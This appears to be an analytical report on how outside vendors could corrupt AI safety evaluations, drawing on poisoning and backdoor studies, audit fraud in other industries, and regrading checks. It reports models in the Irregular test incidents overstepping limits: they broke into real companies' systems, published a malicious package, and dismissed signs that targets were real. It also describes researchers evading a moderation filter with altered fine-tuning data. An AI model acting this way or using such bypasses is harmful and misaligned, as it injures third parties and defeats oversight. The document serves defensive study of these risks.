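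The backdoor survived, at least in the larger models. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. In the largest model, which had four billion parameters, 92.7% of the prompts containing the trigger succeeded, compared with 13.1% in the smallest. When they wrote the poison in another style, the same amount succeeded on only 3.2% in the largest model. In a single run with a different trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%. A poisoner who cannot test the attack on the real model would have trouble predicting which result to expect.

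Larger models may be easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour more readily. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for answering harmful requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserted security holes into code. Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend.

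These results have little bearing on how to corrupt an evaluation, because a false score has the same effect on a report whether the model is small or large. They do show why developers need honest evaluations, since a test after training can catch crude poison only if the people running it report what they find. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models on harmful answers, OpenAI's moderation system detected the behaviour in the finished models and disabled them. The researchers got past the system by slightly altering the data, and GPT-4o's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 94% to 4%.

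The political-bias experiment had no attacker in its scenario. Bowen and colleagues imagined a company that wanted balanced news articles but chose them badly.

### Finding and repairing the damage

Someone who poisons training data usually has to act before the model is finished. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours the developer, who can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. A compromised vendor, by contrast, sees the model's answers before deciding what to report. In the earlier example of a violation-rate test, it could relabel the 30 answers that mattered and leave the other 970 unchanged.

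Inspecting a model for poison is difficult, however. The largest poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean version. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, so an honest vendor could have tested them thoroughly and seen nothing wrong.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers with full access to the models' parameters but not to the training data. No method reliably found every backdoor. Three automated searches found general jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 candidates one by one, did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a developer with a real poisoned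 model would not have that help. They also noticed that poisoned models were often unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could at least raise suspicion.

If a vendor has called dangerous answers safe, any competent person can catch the error by reading the answers, without guessing a secret phrase as they might have to with a backdoor planted through poisoned data. But if the vendor has falsely reported finding no weakness, the developer has to search for the weakness again, much as it would search for a backdoor.

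Corrupted evaluations also tend to be cheaper to fix than poisoned training data. The developer can pay for another test and leave the model as it is until the result arrives. Removing poisoned data may require finding the bad examples and retraining the model from a point before they entered. Some training methods limit the damage in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a method for learning from comparisons that tolerates a limited number of reversed labels. A vendor that supplied most of the labels could exceed that limit.

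Repeating one test may not undo all the effects of a corrupted evaluation. Developers compare each new model with the last one, so if a vendor understated the dangers of last year's model, an accurate result this year may look like a sudden jump. If the vendor overstated them, a dangerous new model may seem no more dangerous than the last. A developer that discovers a compromised vendor therefore has to recheck old results as well as the latest one. Correcting a score also won't undo any harm a released model has already done.

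### When an evaluation feeds back into training

The distinction between changing a model and changing beliefs about it holds only as long as the developer keeps evaluation results out of training, and developers often have good reasons to use those results in training.

#### Choosing between versions

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and may use ratings to decide which one to keep. Microsoft's red team tested several checkpoints of GPT-5, although OpenAI does not say whether the results affected which one it chose.

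A false rating can change which checkpoint people use, but it leaves the checkpoints themselves unchanged. If ten candidates have violation rates between 1% and 4%, a compromised vendor can steer the developer to the 4% model but cannot produce one with a rate of 10%. If the developer kept the other checkpoints, it can reverse the mistake by switching to a better one.

The damage can grow when the developer continues training from the chosen version and then chooses again. If the violation rate starts at 4%, and each round produces one candidate that lowers it by a tenth and another that raises it by a tenth, five rounds of choosing the better candidate bring the rate to about 2.4%. If corrupted evaluations lead the developer to choose the worse one each time, the rate reaches about 6.4%. Each choice has a small effect, and nobody has inserted a bad example into the training data, but the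 vendor has helped to shape the model. To undo this, the developer has to repeat five rounds of training.

#### Reusing red-team data

OpenAI writes that it also used data from its GPT-5 attack-planning campaign, which involved 25 security specialists, to refine its safeguards and policies. Reusing the data is sensible because expert attacks are expensive, but it means a dishonest tester could have done damage twice. If the tester had marked a detailed attack plan as the safer answer, the false rating would have slightly shifted the published win rate, and it might also have trained a safeguard to allow similar plans. OpenAI does not say whether it reused the ratings, the conversations, or both. A tester who withheld a successful attack would have kept it out of both the evaluation and the data used to refine the safeguards.

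Scoring was more directly connected to training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The main model then scored 0.052 in a test on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that these scores were wrong. But if OpenAI had used a faulty scoring method for both training and testing, the model would have learned to score well by that method, and the test would have shown an improvement whether or not users saw one.

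#### Training an automated judge

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and someone has to supply the judges' training examples and instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such judges, identifies *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) as the first formal study of how an attacker could plant a backdoor in one.

One of the paper's experiments used a small Llama model that labels prompts as toxic or harmless. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised the share of toxic prompts it labeled harmless from 45.0% to 82.9% (the paper's abstract gives 89%). Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%, so a developer's usual checks would not have revealed the poisoning. Whoever supplied the poisoned labels would not have needed to falsify later safety ratings, because the model would have produced false ones automatically.

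Most of the paper concerns judges that score answers from 1 to 5. In these experiments, the attacker also controlled the model being tested, which Tong and colleagues trained to put the trigger in every answer. An attacker with full control over which training examples to corrupt, who poisoned 10% of them, raised the model's average score from 1.5 to 4.9. A malicious annotator, who can change examples and labels but cannot choose which part of the data to corrupt, raised it only to 3.0. A subtler trigger based on writing style worked better for the annotator, but the judge's accuracy on normal answers fell by almost 19 points, which might have exposed the attack. The annotator gained nothing when the judge had to choose between two answers.

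A single dishonest annotator is therefore a smaller threat than the headline figures suggest. A vendor that supplies a judge's whole training set is closer to full control. It may not need to control the tested model either. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues put the trigger in the question instead of the answer, and 60% of answers got the top score. A vendor that writes the test questions could do the same.

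Tong and colleagues easily removed the backdoor in their experiments by averaging the parameters of two judges trained for different kinds of rating, which cut the attack's success rate from 93.8% to zero. Developers could do this as a precaution without knowing the trigger, though an attacker who expected it might design a backdoor that is harder to remove.

An attacker can corrupt a judge model by changing only its written instructions, without touching its training data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for rewordings that kept a judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark but lowered it elsewhere. In the worst case, benchmark accuracy rose slightly, from 68.6% to 70.6%, while agreement with human labels on a different set of safety comparisons fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. Human reviewers generally preferred the altered instructions to the originals.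 A majority vote of three judges recovered less than four percentage points of the loss in every test.

Ding and colleagues then trained chatbots on the judges' ratings. A separate model compared them with chatbots trained under the original instructions and preferred the latter in every setting, by margins from 57% to 76%. In one example, the altered instructions treated refusal as the safest response, and the resulting chatbot refused harmless questions. The evaluation had produced bad training data, which in that example made the chatbot less useful rather than more dangerous.

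Outside specialists already help shape this kind of grading. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to design questions about biological threats and detailed marking schemes for them, and it adjusted the scheme and the automated grader using feedback from a biosecurity expert. There is no sign that anyone abused this position, but someone who did could have influenced every later grade without changing any by hand.

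### One vendor for the data and the test

The risk of releasing a model with an unnoticed flaw is roughly the chance that the model has the flaw multiplied by the chance that testing misses it. Poisoning raises the chance of a flaw, and a corrupted evaluation raises the chance of a miss. In a hypothetical case where 5% of models have a serious flaw and honest testing misses 20% of them, the risk is 1%. A vendor that raises the chance of a miss to 90% raises the risk to 4.5%. A poisoner who raises the chance of a flaw to 60% raises the risk to 12% if testing stays honest. An attacker who does both raises it to 54%.

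A well-hidden backdoor can reach a similar figure even under honest evaluation, since testers are unlikely to stumble on the trigger. An attacker skilled enough to build one gains little from also controlling the evaluation. Controlling both the data and the evaluation is more useful to a clumsy attacker. Thousands of openly harmful training examples will probably produce a model that misbehaves in plain view, and an honest evaluation would catch it. If the company that supplied the examples also runs the evaluation, the attacker needs neither a trigger nor much knowledge of machine learning.

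A vendor that supplies both the training data and the safety test could also cheat without poisoning data or falsifying ratings. If it knows which questions will be in the test, it can supply training examples that teach the model to handle those questions well but neglect similar ones. The model's test answers would then deserve to pass, and an independent grader would agree with every label. Only new questions would reveal that the model had learned little beyond the ones in the test.

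Something similar happens by accident with automated judges. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the model trained on its own answers. For one of the small models, each judge gave the version trained on its answers a win rate about 24% higher, on average, than the mean of the two judges' figures. The effect almost vanished between GPT-4o and Llama. Where the bias existed, it grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and it mainly affected subjective questions. A vendor might cause the same bias with human raters if it trained them to prefer a certain style of answer, had them write training examples, and later had them evaluate the model.

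A successful backdoor planted through poisoned training data is probably worse than a single corrupted evaluation, setting aside attacks that combine the two. The attacker chooses what the backdoor does and when, and it can stay in the model long after release, even if every tester was honest. But planting a backdoor takes more skill and may fail, whereas a bribed grader only needs to know which score to lower.

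Corrupted evaluations are a greater concern than poisoned training data for dangerous capabilities. A few hundred poisoned documents are unlikely to make a model better at virology, but ordinary training can, and a vendor can then hide the improvement. Testing by several unconnected groups, or strong safeguards applied as a precaution, would make this concealment much less dangerous, but neither would help much against a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries.

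Outsiders cannot easily judge how often developers use the same company to help train a model and to test it. Anthropic's system cards, for example, do not name its crowd-work platforms, so a reader cannot tell whether the people who did the two jobs worked for the same firm.

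## Known failures of outside testers, in AI and in other industries

Outsiders tend to learn which vendors a developer uses only when something goes wrong. The cases that have become public are accidents, poor work and break-ins. None shows that a vendor, an employee or an intruder falsified a safety evaluation. That is limited comfort, because the largest accident went unnoticed for months. Older industries have documented cases of fraud by outside testers, which give a better idea of why testers cheat and how they get caught.

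### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a startup, measures how well new models can hack before developers release them. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off the model's usual safeguards for these tests to see its full ability, so the model must not be able to reach real systems. In the first half of 2026, some of Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used these connections to break into real organizations' systems.

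The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). A week earlier, Anthropic had started searching its records for runs in which a Claude model got online. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions.

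Four of the six runs had the same victim. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise whose name happened to match a real website's address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into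 one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete because the AI agent it used to save time missed a set of transcripts. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic reports finding these in August, along with a fourth incident from January 2026 that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest one back by three months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

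The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with the evidence altered, and decided that they had been too ready to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and too willing to do harm to finish the task. Their conduct was a separate problem from the open connection, which was still an accident.

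#### Four developers, one vendor

Irregular learned of the fault on July 27 from a customer, Anthropic. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. The developers then disclosed the incidents publicly, one at a time.

| Developer | Made public | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30, with a fourth incident added later | Attacked outside systems in seven runs |
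| OpenAI | August 4 | Broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name |
| Meta | By August 7 | Broke into one outside company |
| Google | September 18 | Got into three companies' systems |

OpenAI (2026) describes its incident as a basic attack through a misconfigured environment, with no sophisticated escape. Google's three break-ins took place in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Gemini model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and that it stopped each time once it identified the company as real. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing other outlets, reports that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment and so did not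 disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the shared cause makes this a story about managing suppliers rather than model capability. That seems right about the open connection, though Anthropic's later findings suggest that the models' behavior was also part of the problem. Sharing a vendor exposed four developers to the same mistake, but it also helped in one respect, because Anthropic's search led to a warning for OpenAI, which might not have found out otherwise.

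Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the name that matched a real website. Its engineers had checked the name when they designed the test but missed the site, which was obscure. The company attributes the incidents to a single evaluation scenario and says that later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

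Irregular published its account in August and did not say how many incidents there had been. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that several incidents with one cause are still several incidents. He also complains that outside readers cannot check anything in the post. The second complaint is more serious for a developer deciding whether to keep trusting a vendor's numbers.

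The companies describe the cause somewhat differently. Anthropic mentions a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner. Irregular calls the access unintentional but says realistic tests sometimes need a controlled connection. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically ran with internet access. If so, each side may have assumed the other had the same test in mind.

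#### Why nobody noticed

The transcripts already contained the evidence. Each affected Claude run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the fact.

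A sample is unlikely to catch a problem that occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have given Anthropic about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewer would also have had to recognize the problem. Irregular reasonably points out that its logs are full of attacks because attacking is the exercise, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the trouble usually started hundreds of steps into a run.

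Even so, closer monitoring can work. In a separate incident that July, models from OpenAI and another developer took actions outside the permitted network during tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

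The accident probably had little effect on the scores, because seven runs could hardly have moved an average over so many. The greater concern for developers is that a model published malware under a false pretext and nobody read the transcript. A vendor that changed a few scores or discarded a model's best runs would have left much less evidence.

The reforms so far deal mainly with containment. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Test environments must be sealed off by default, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model which systems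 are off limits, and monitor it as it works. These rules protect the public from the model, but they give the developer less protection from a dishonest vendor because the vendor does the monitoring.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an outside group that also tests its models. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation yet.

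METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a different incident that is easy to confuse with these. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report examines how the models coordinated that attack over several days. OpenAI states that the Irregular incident was separate, but the news from Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

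### Break-ins at Mercor and METR

A vendor's results can be unsafe even when all its staff are honest, if someone else gets into its systems. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to do paid work for AI developers, and it supplied some participants for Anthropic's bioweapons trial of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malware in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. This affected thousands of companies, including Mercor. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems between March 24 and March 30, and the intruder downloaded data, including personal information about the specialists.

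The full extent of the theft is less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hackers' claims and court filings describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects during its investigation.

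Neither Mercor's notice nor these press reports state whether the intruder altered any records. Such notices are meant to warn people that someone has their personal information, so it isn't evidence either way that this one omits ratings and scores. TeamPCP had designed the malware to collect database passwords and cloud keys, which often let the holder edit records as well as copy them. An intruder with such access could have relabelled unsafe answers in bulk. But Lapsus$ put the data up for auction, and a gang that sells stolen data has no obvious reason to alter the original records.

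Copying data can still make later fraud easier. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed developers' labelling protocols and their criteria for selecting data. Someone who knew how raters were supposed to mark answers could much more easily write false ratings that looked right.

Organizations that test models but aren't ordinary vendors face the same danger. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to get internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treats both as near-misses.

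### Spam in a project for Google

A vendor's workers can also deceive it. Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems, and the work often required advanced degrees. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes a report by *Inc.* magazine, which had obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning taken from ChatGPT.

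Former contractors told *Inc.* that nobody verified degrees or ran background checks. One, who had managed a queue of work, recalled that Scale AI's allocation staff once added 800 spammers to a single team. Many spammers got paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect machine-written text.

A Scale AI spokesperson replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a vendor could receive a great deal of spam and filter out most of it. The available reporting does not show how much reached Google.

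This case involved training data, not a safety test, and the spammers apparently wanted money rather than any particular result. It is relevant because evaluations can use the same sort of crowd, whose careless ratings could hide a regression. Google had asked for experts and had to rely on Scale AI to find out whether it was getting them.

### When the plant pays its own auditor

These cases provide little evidence on whether paying a tester makes the tester less honest. Measuring that requires changing who pays and then comparing the testers' results with the truth. Economists did both in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee directly. The rules already limited how many plants an auditor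 could take on and how many years in a row an auditor could return to the same plant.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. They picked 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system:

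- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported;
- staff from engineering colleges revisited a random 20% of the sites and repeated the readings, which the researchers called back-checks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the back-checks earned more.

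The researchers also had independent readings taken at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a false reading would let a plant pass without arousing suspicion. Many auditors had probably not measured anything, since the going price for an audit was often too low to cover the work.

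Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. That makes it hard to blame the old results on a few bad auditors or a lack of skill.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The average reduction was modest, and most of it came from the heaviest polluters. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

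The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Central payment without back-checks might have made auditors lazy instead of corrupt. More checking is not always enough, either. In a related experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists arranged for the regulator to inspect some plants about twice as often. Average pollution hardly fell, because the extra visits went to randomly chosen plants, and inspectors were already concentrating on the worst offenders.

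Payment can also influence testers who don't fabricate results. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies it rated, while its rival Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while it alone charged the companies. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A credit rating is an opinion, like a biologist's decision to score a model's help as a 3 rather than a 4, so an analyst can lean one way without writing anything false.

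### Falsified drug tests

In the drug industry, testers have deceived their own clients. A company that wants to sell a generic medicine usually has to show that it delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original does, and about as fast. Many companies hire a contract laboratory to give both versions to volunteers and analyse their blood.

Cetero Research did this kind of analysis in Houston. After a former employee complained about misconduct there, the company investigated, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the laboratory in 2010. On at least 1,900 occasions between April 2005 and June 2009, the records listed work as done by a technician who was not at the facility at the time. In July 2011, the FDA told drug companies that it could not rely on the laboratory's analyses from a period of about five years, and that they might have to repeat or replace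 the tests.

Garver and Seife (2013) reported in ProPublica's *FDA Let Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* that about 100 drugs had gone on sale in the United States based at least partly on the Houston work. The FDA did not name the drugs and left them on the market while it reviewed the evidence. It judged the risk to patients low.

French inspectors uncovered the second case in 2014, when they examined nine trials at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. In all nine, staff had presented one volunteer's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heartbeat, as another's. The practice had gone on for at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that had relied on GVK's trials. In 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them. It exempted more than 300 others because companies could supply enough evidence from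 other sources.

The heart traces were not needed to show that the generic drugs matched the originals, and the agency had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective. GVK disputed the findings. The agency reasoned that so many staff had falsified one kind of record for so long that it could no longer trust the rest. A developer that caught a vendor inventing a few raters' qualifications would similarly have to decide whether to trust any rating the vendor had ever supplied.

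Someone deliberately falsified records in both laboratories, but not necessarily to get a bad drug approved. Copying a heart trace saves the trouble of recording another one. Such fraud makes results unreliable without pushing them in a chosen direction, unlike the Gujarat auditors' readings, which consistently favoured the plant. A red-teaming vendor that billed for tests it never ran would be committing the same kind of fraud as the laboratories, although its report of no problems would still favour the model.

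An insider exposed the fraud in Houston, and inspectors with legal authority found it in Hyderabad by going through the original records. In neither case did a drug company discover it by noticing odd results. The giveaways were mundane, such as an absent technician or the same heartbeat appearing twice. No comparable inspector routinely visits AI vendors. The lack of a public fraud case in AI may therefore mean that vendors are honest, or that too few people are in a position to find the dishonest ones.

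### How far the comparison goes

Drug testing and AI testing are most alike in that the client usually doesn't see the work being done. Drug companies did not watch Cetero's technicians, and AI developers seldom watch a vendor's raters. Both industries also concentrate their testing in a few specialist firms, so a single failure can have wide effects. GVK's failure affected hundreds of products, and Irregular's reached four of the largest AI developers.

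Gujarat is a weaker match because the plants hired auditors to satisfy the regulator. They already had a fair idea of how much they polluted, and a truthful report of a violation could only hurt them. An AI developer often does not know whether its model can help someone build a weapon, and it hires a vendor partly to find out. If the vendor hides a weakness, the developer may discover it after release, at great expense. A developer buying private advice could well want the truth more than the plants did.

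How much a developer wants honest results probably depends on the test. If a vendor wrongly reports that users prefer a new model, the developer soon loses customers, so it has good reason to want accurate ratings. If the vendor understates how much the model helps with building a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, as the smoke did in Gujarat. Developers also publish outside results in system cards, so the findings they use privately also serve to reassure customers and governments. The more weight outsiders give to those results, the more a developer gains from favorable ones, even if they are inaccurate.

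The person who hires a vendor doesn't always want what the company wants. The safety staff may want every flaw found, while the manager responsible for the launch wants a clean report quickly. A vendor that hopes for another contract has to guess which of them will decide whether it gets one. A client can also want accurate results and not get them. Drug companies had to replace studies they had already paid for, and there is no public evidence that they had asked either laboratory to cheat.

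The Gujarat remedies would also be harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the two figures, but no instrument can determine whether a model's advice on virology deserves a 3 or a 4. Random assignment works when many auditors can do the job, but only a few firms can run advanced hacking tests or recruit experts in biological weapons. Back-checks would be easier to apply, because someone else can reread a saved transcript if the developer has it.

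Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, when its staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This removed one of the usual pressures on outside testers, but Anthropic still controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say that redactions had taken place.

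Such powers do not always lead to interference. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and the METR reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. A tester that takes no fee can still lose its access. METR needs a developer's consent before it can examine the next unreleased model, whereas under Gujarat's new system a plant could not get rid of an auditor who reported high readings.

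## Checks that can expose a corrupted evaluation

French inspectors exposed the electrocardiogram fraud in Hyderabad by checking the original records. An AI developer can check a vendor's work in much the same way, though some products leave more records to check than others.

### Judging the same answers again

Regrading means having someone independent judge the same transcripts again. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, a vendor relabelled 30 violations as safe. If the developer regrades 100 answers at random, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those 30. At two minutes an answer, the work takes a little over three hours. The developer should draw the sample after the vendor has submitted its labels, since a vendor that knew the sample in advance could label only those answers honestly.

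One wrong label is only weak evidence of corruption, though. If an honest vendor missed eight of the 40 violations, a sample of 100 answers it had marked safe would include at least one of the eight about 59% of the time. For the corrupt vendor, the figure is 96%.

A larger sample separates the two cases much better. Among 400 answers marked safe, the developer would expect about 12 hidden violations from the corrupt vendor and three from the honest one. The developer should spend the extra reading on answers marked safe, because only those can contain hidden violations. Regrading the few answers the vendor flagged is still worthwhile, to see whether the vendor's errors all go in one direction.

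A sample with no errors can still miss the corruption. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, which is the share of labels the corrupt vendor changed.

For comparison ratings, the developer can have independent raters judge some of the same pairs and compare their win rate with the vendor's. If the vendor had reversed enough ratings to turn a tie into a 65.1% win rate, independent raters who judged 500 of the pairs would report about 50%, give or take 4.4 points. Specialist work is harder to regrade because few people can judge a virology protocol, and some of them may work for the same vendor.

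### Software as a second grader

A language model can regrade thousands of answers cheaply, and researchers have measured how often such graders are wrong. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four freely available safety graders on 100 answers, half of them harmful. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, compared an automated grader with people on 500 answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) made the same comparison on 270 answers.

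| Grader | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Eiras and colleagues) | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Eiras and colleagues) | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench's classifier (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 10% |
| The grader in *SARSteer* | 2% | 14% |
| The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |

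The last row differs from the published rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, which count the errors as shares of all 270 answers.

Graders this error-prone should not overrule a vendor, but they can be used to select answers for people to read. Suppose a grader with Llama Guard's error rates checked the 990 answers that the corrupt vendor had marked safe. It would flag about 29 of the 30 hidden violations, along with about 115 safe answers. Someone who read those 144 answers would find nearly all the hidden violations, whereas a random sample of 144 would contain only about four.

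The false alarms are a reason not to accuse anyone based on the software's results alone. A vendor that had labelled every answer correctly would still face about 115 disagreements, all suggesting that it had hidden a violation. Other graders tend to miss violations instead. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, the language model Fanar missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions cut the ratio to about five. One-sided errors can therefore occur without corruption, so a developer needs to measure a grader's usual bias using answers labelled by the developer's own staff.

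Agreement between two automated graders is also easy to overrate. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two such graders judging whether a model had given unsafe help agreed on 95.2% of answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that automated graders recognize explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had already learned. If a developer's policy is stricter than usual, for example because children use the product, such a grader might pass answers that the policy forbids.

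The weakest results come from red-teaming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models and had people check 6,642 answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. They upheld 1,437, or 22%. Four other graders, tested on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did only slightly better than chance on average. Using more graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. The study reveals little about missed violations, since people labelled only answers that the first grader had flagged. It suggests that a developer who relies on software to check a red team's transcripts will waste time on false alarms.

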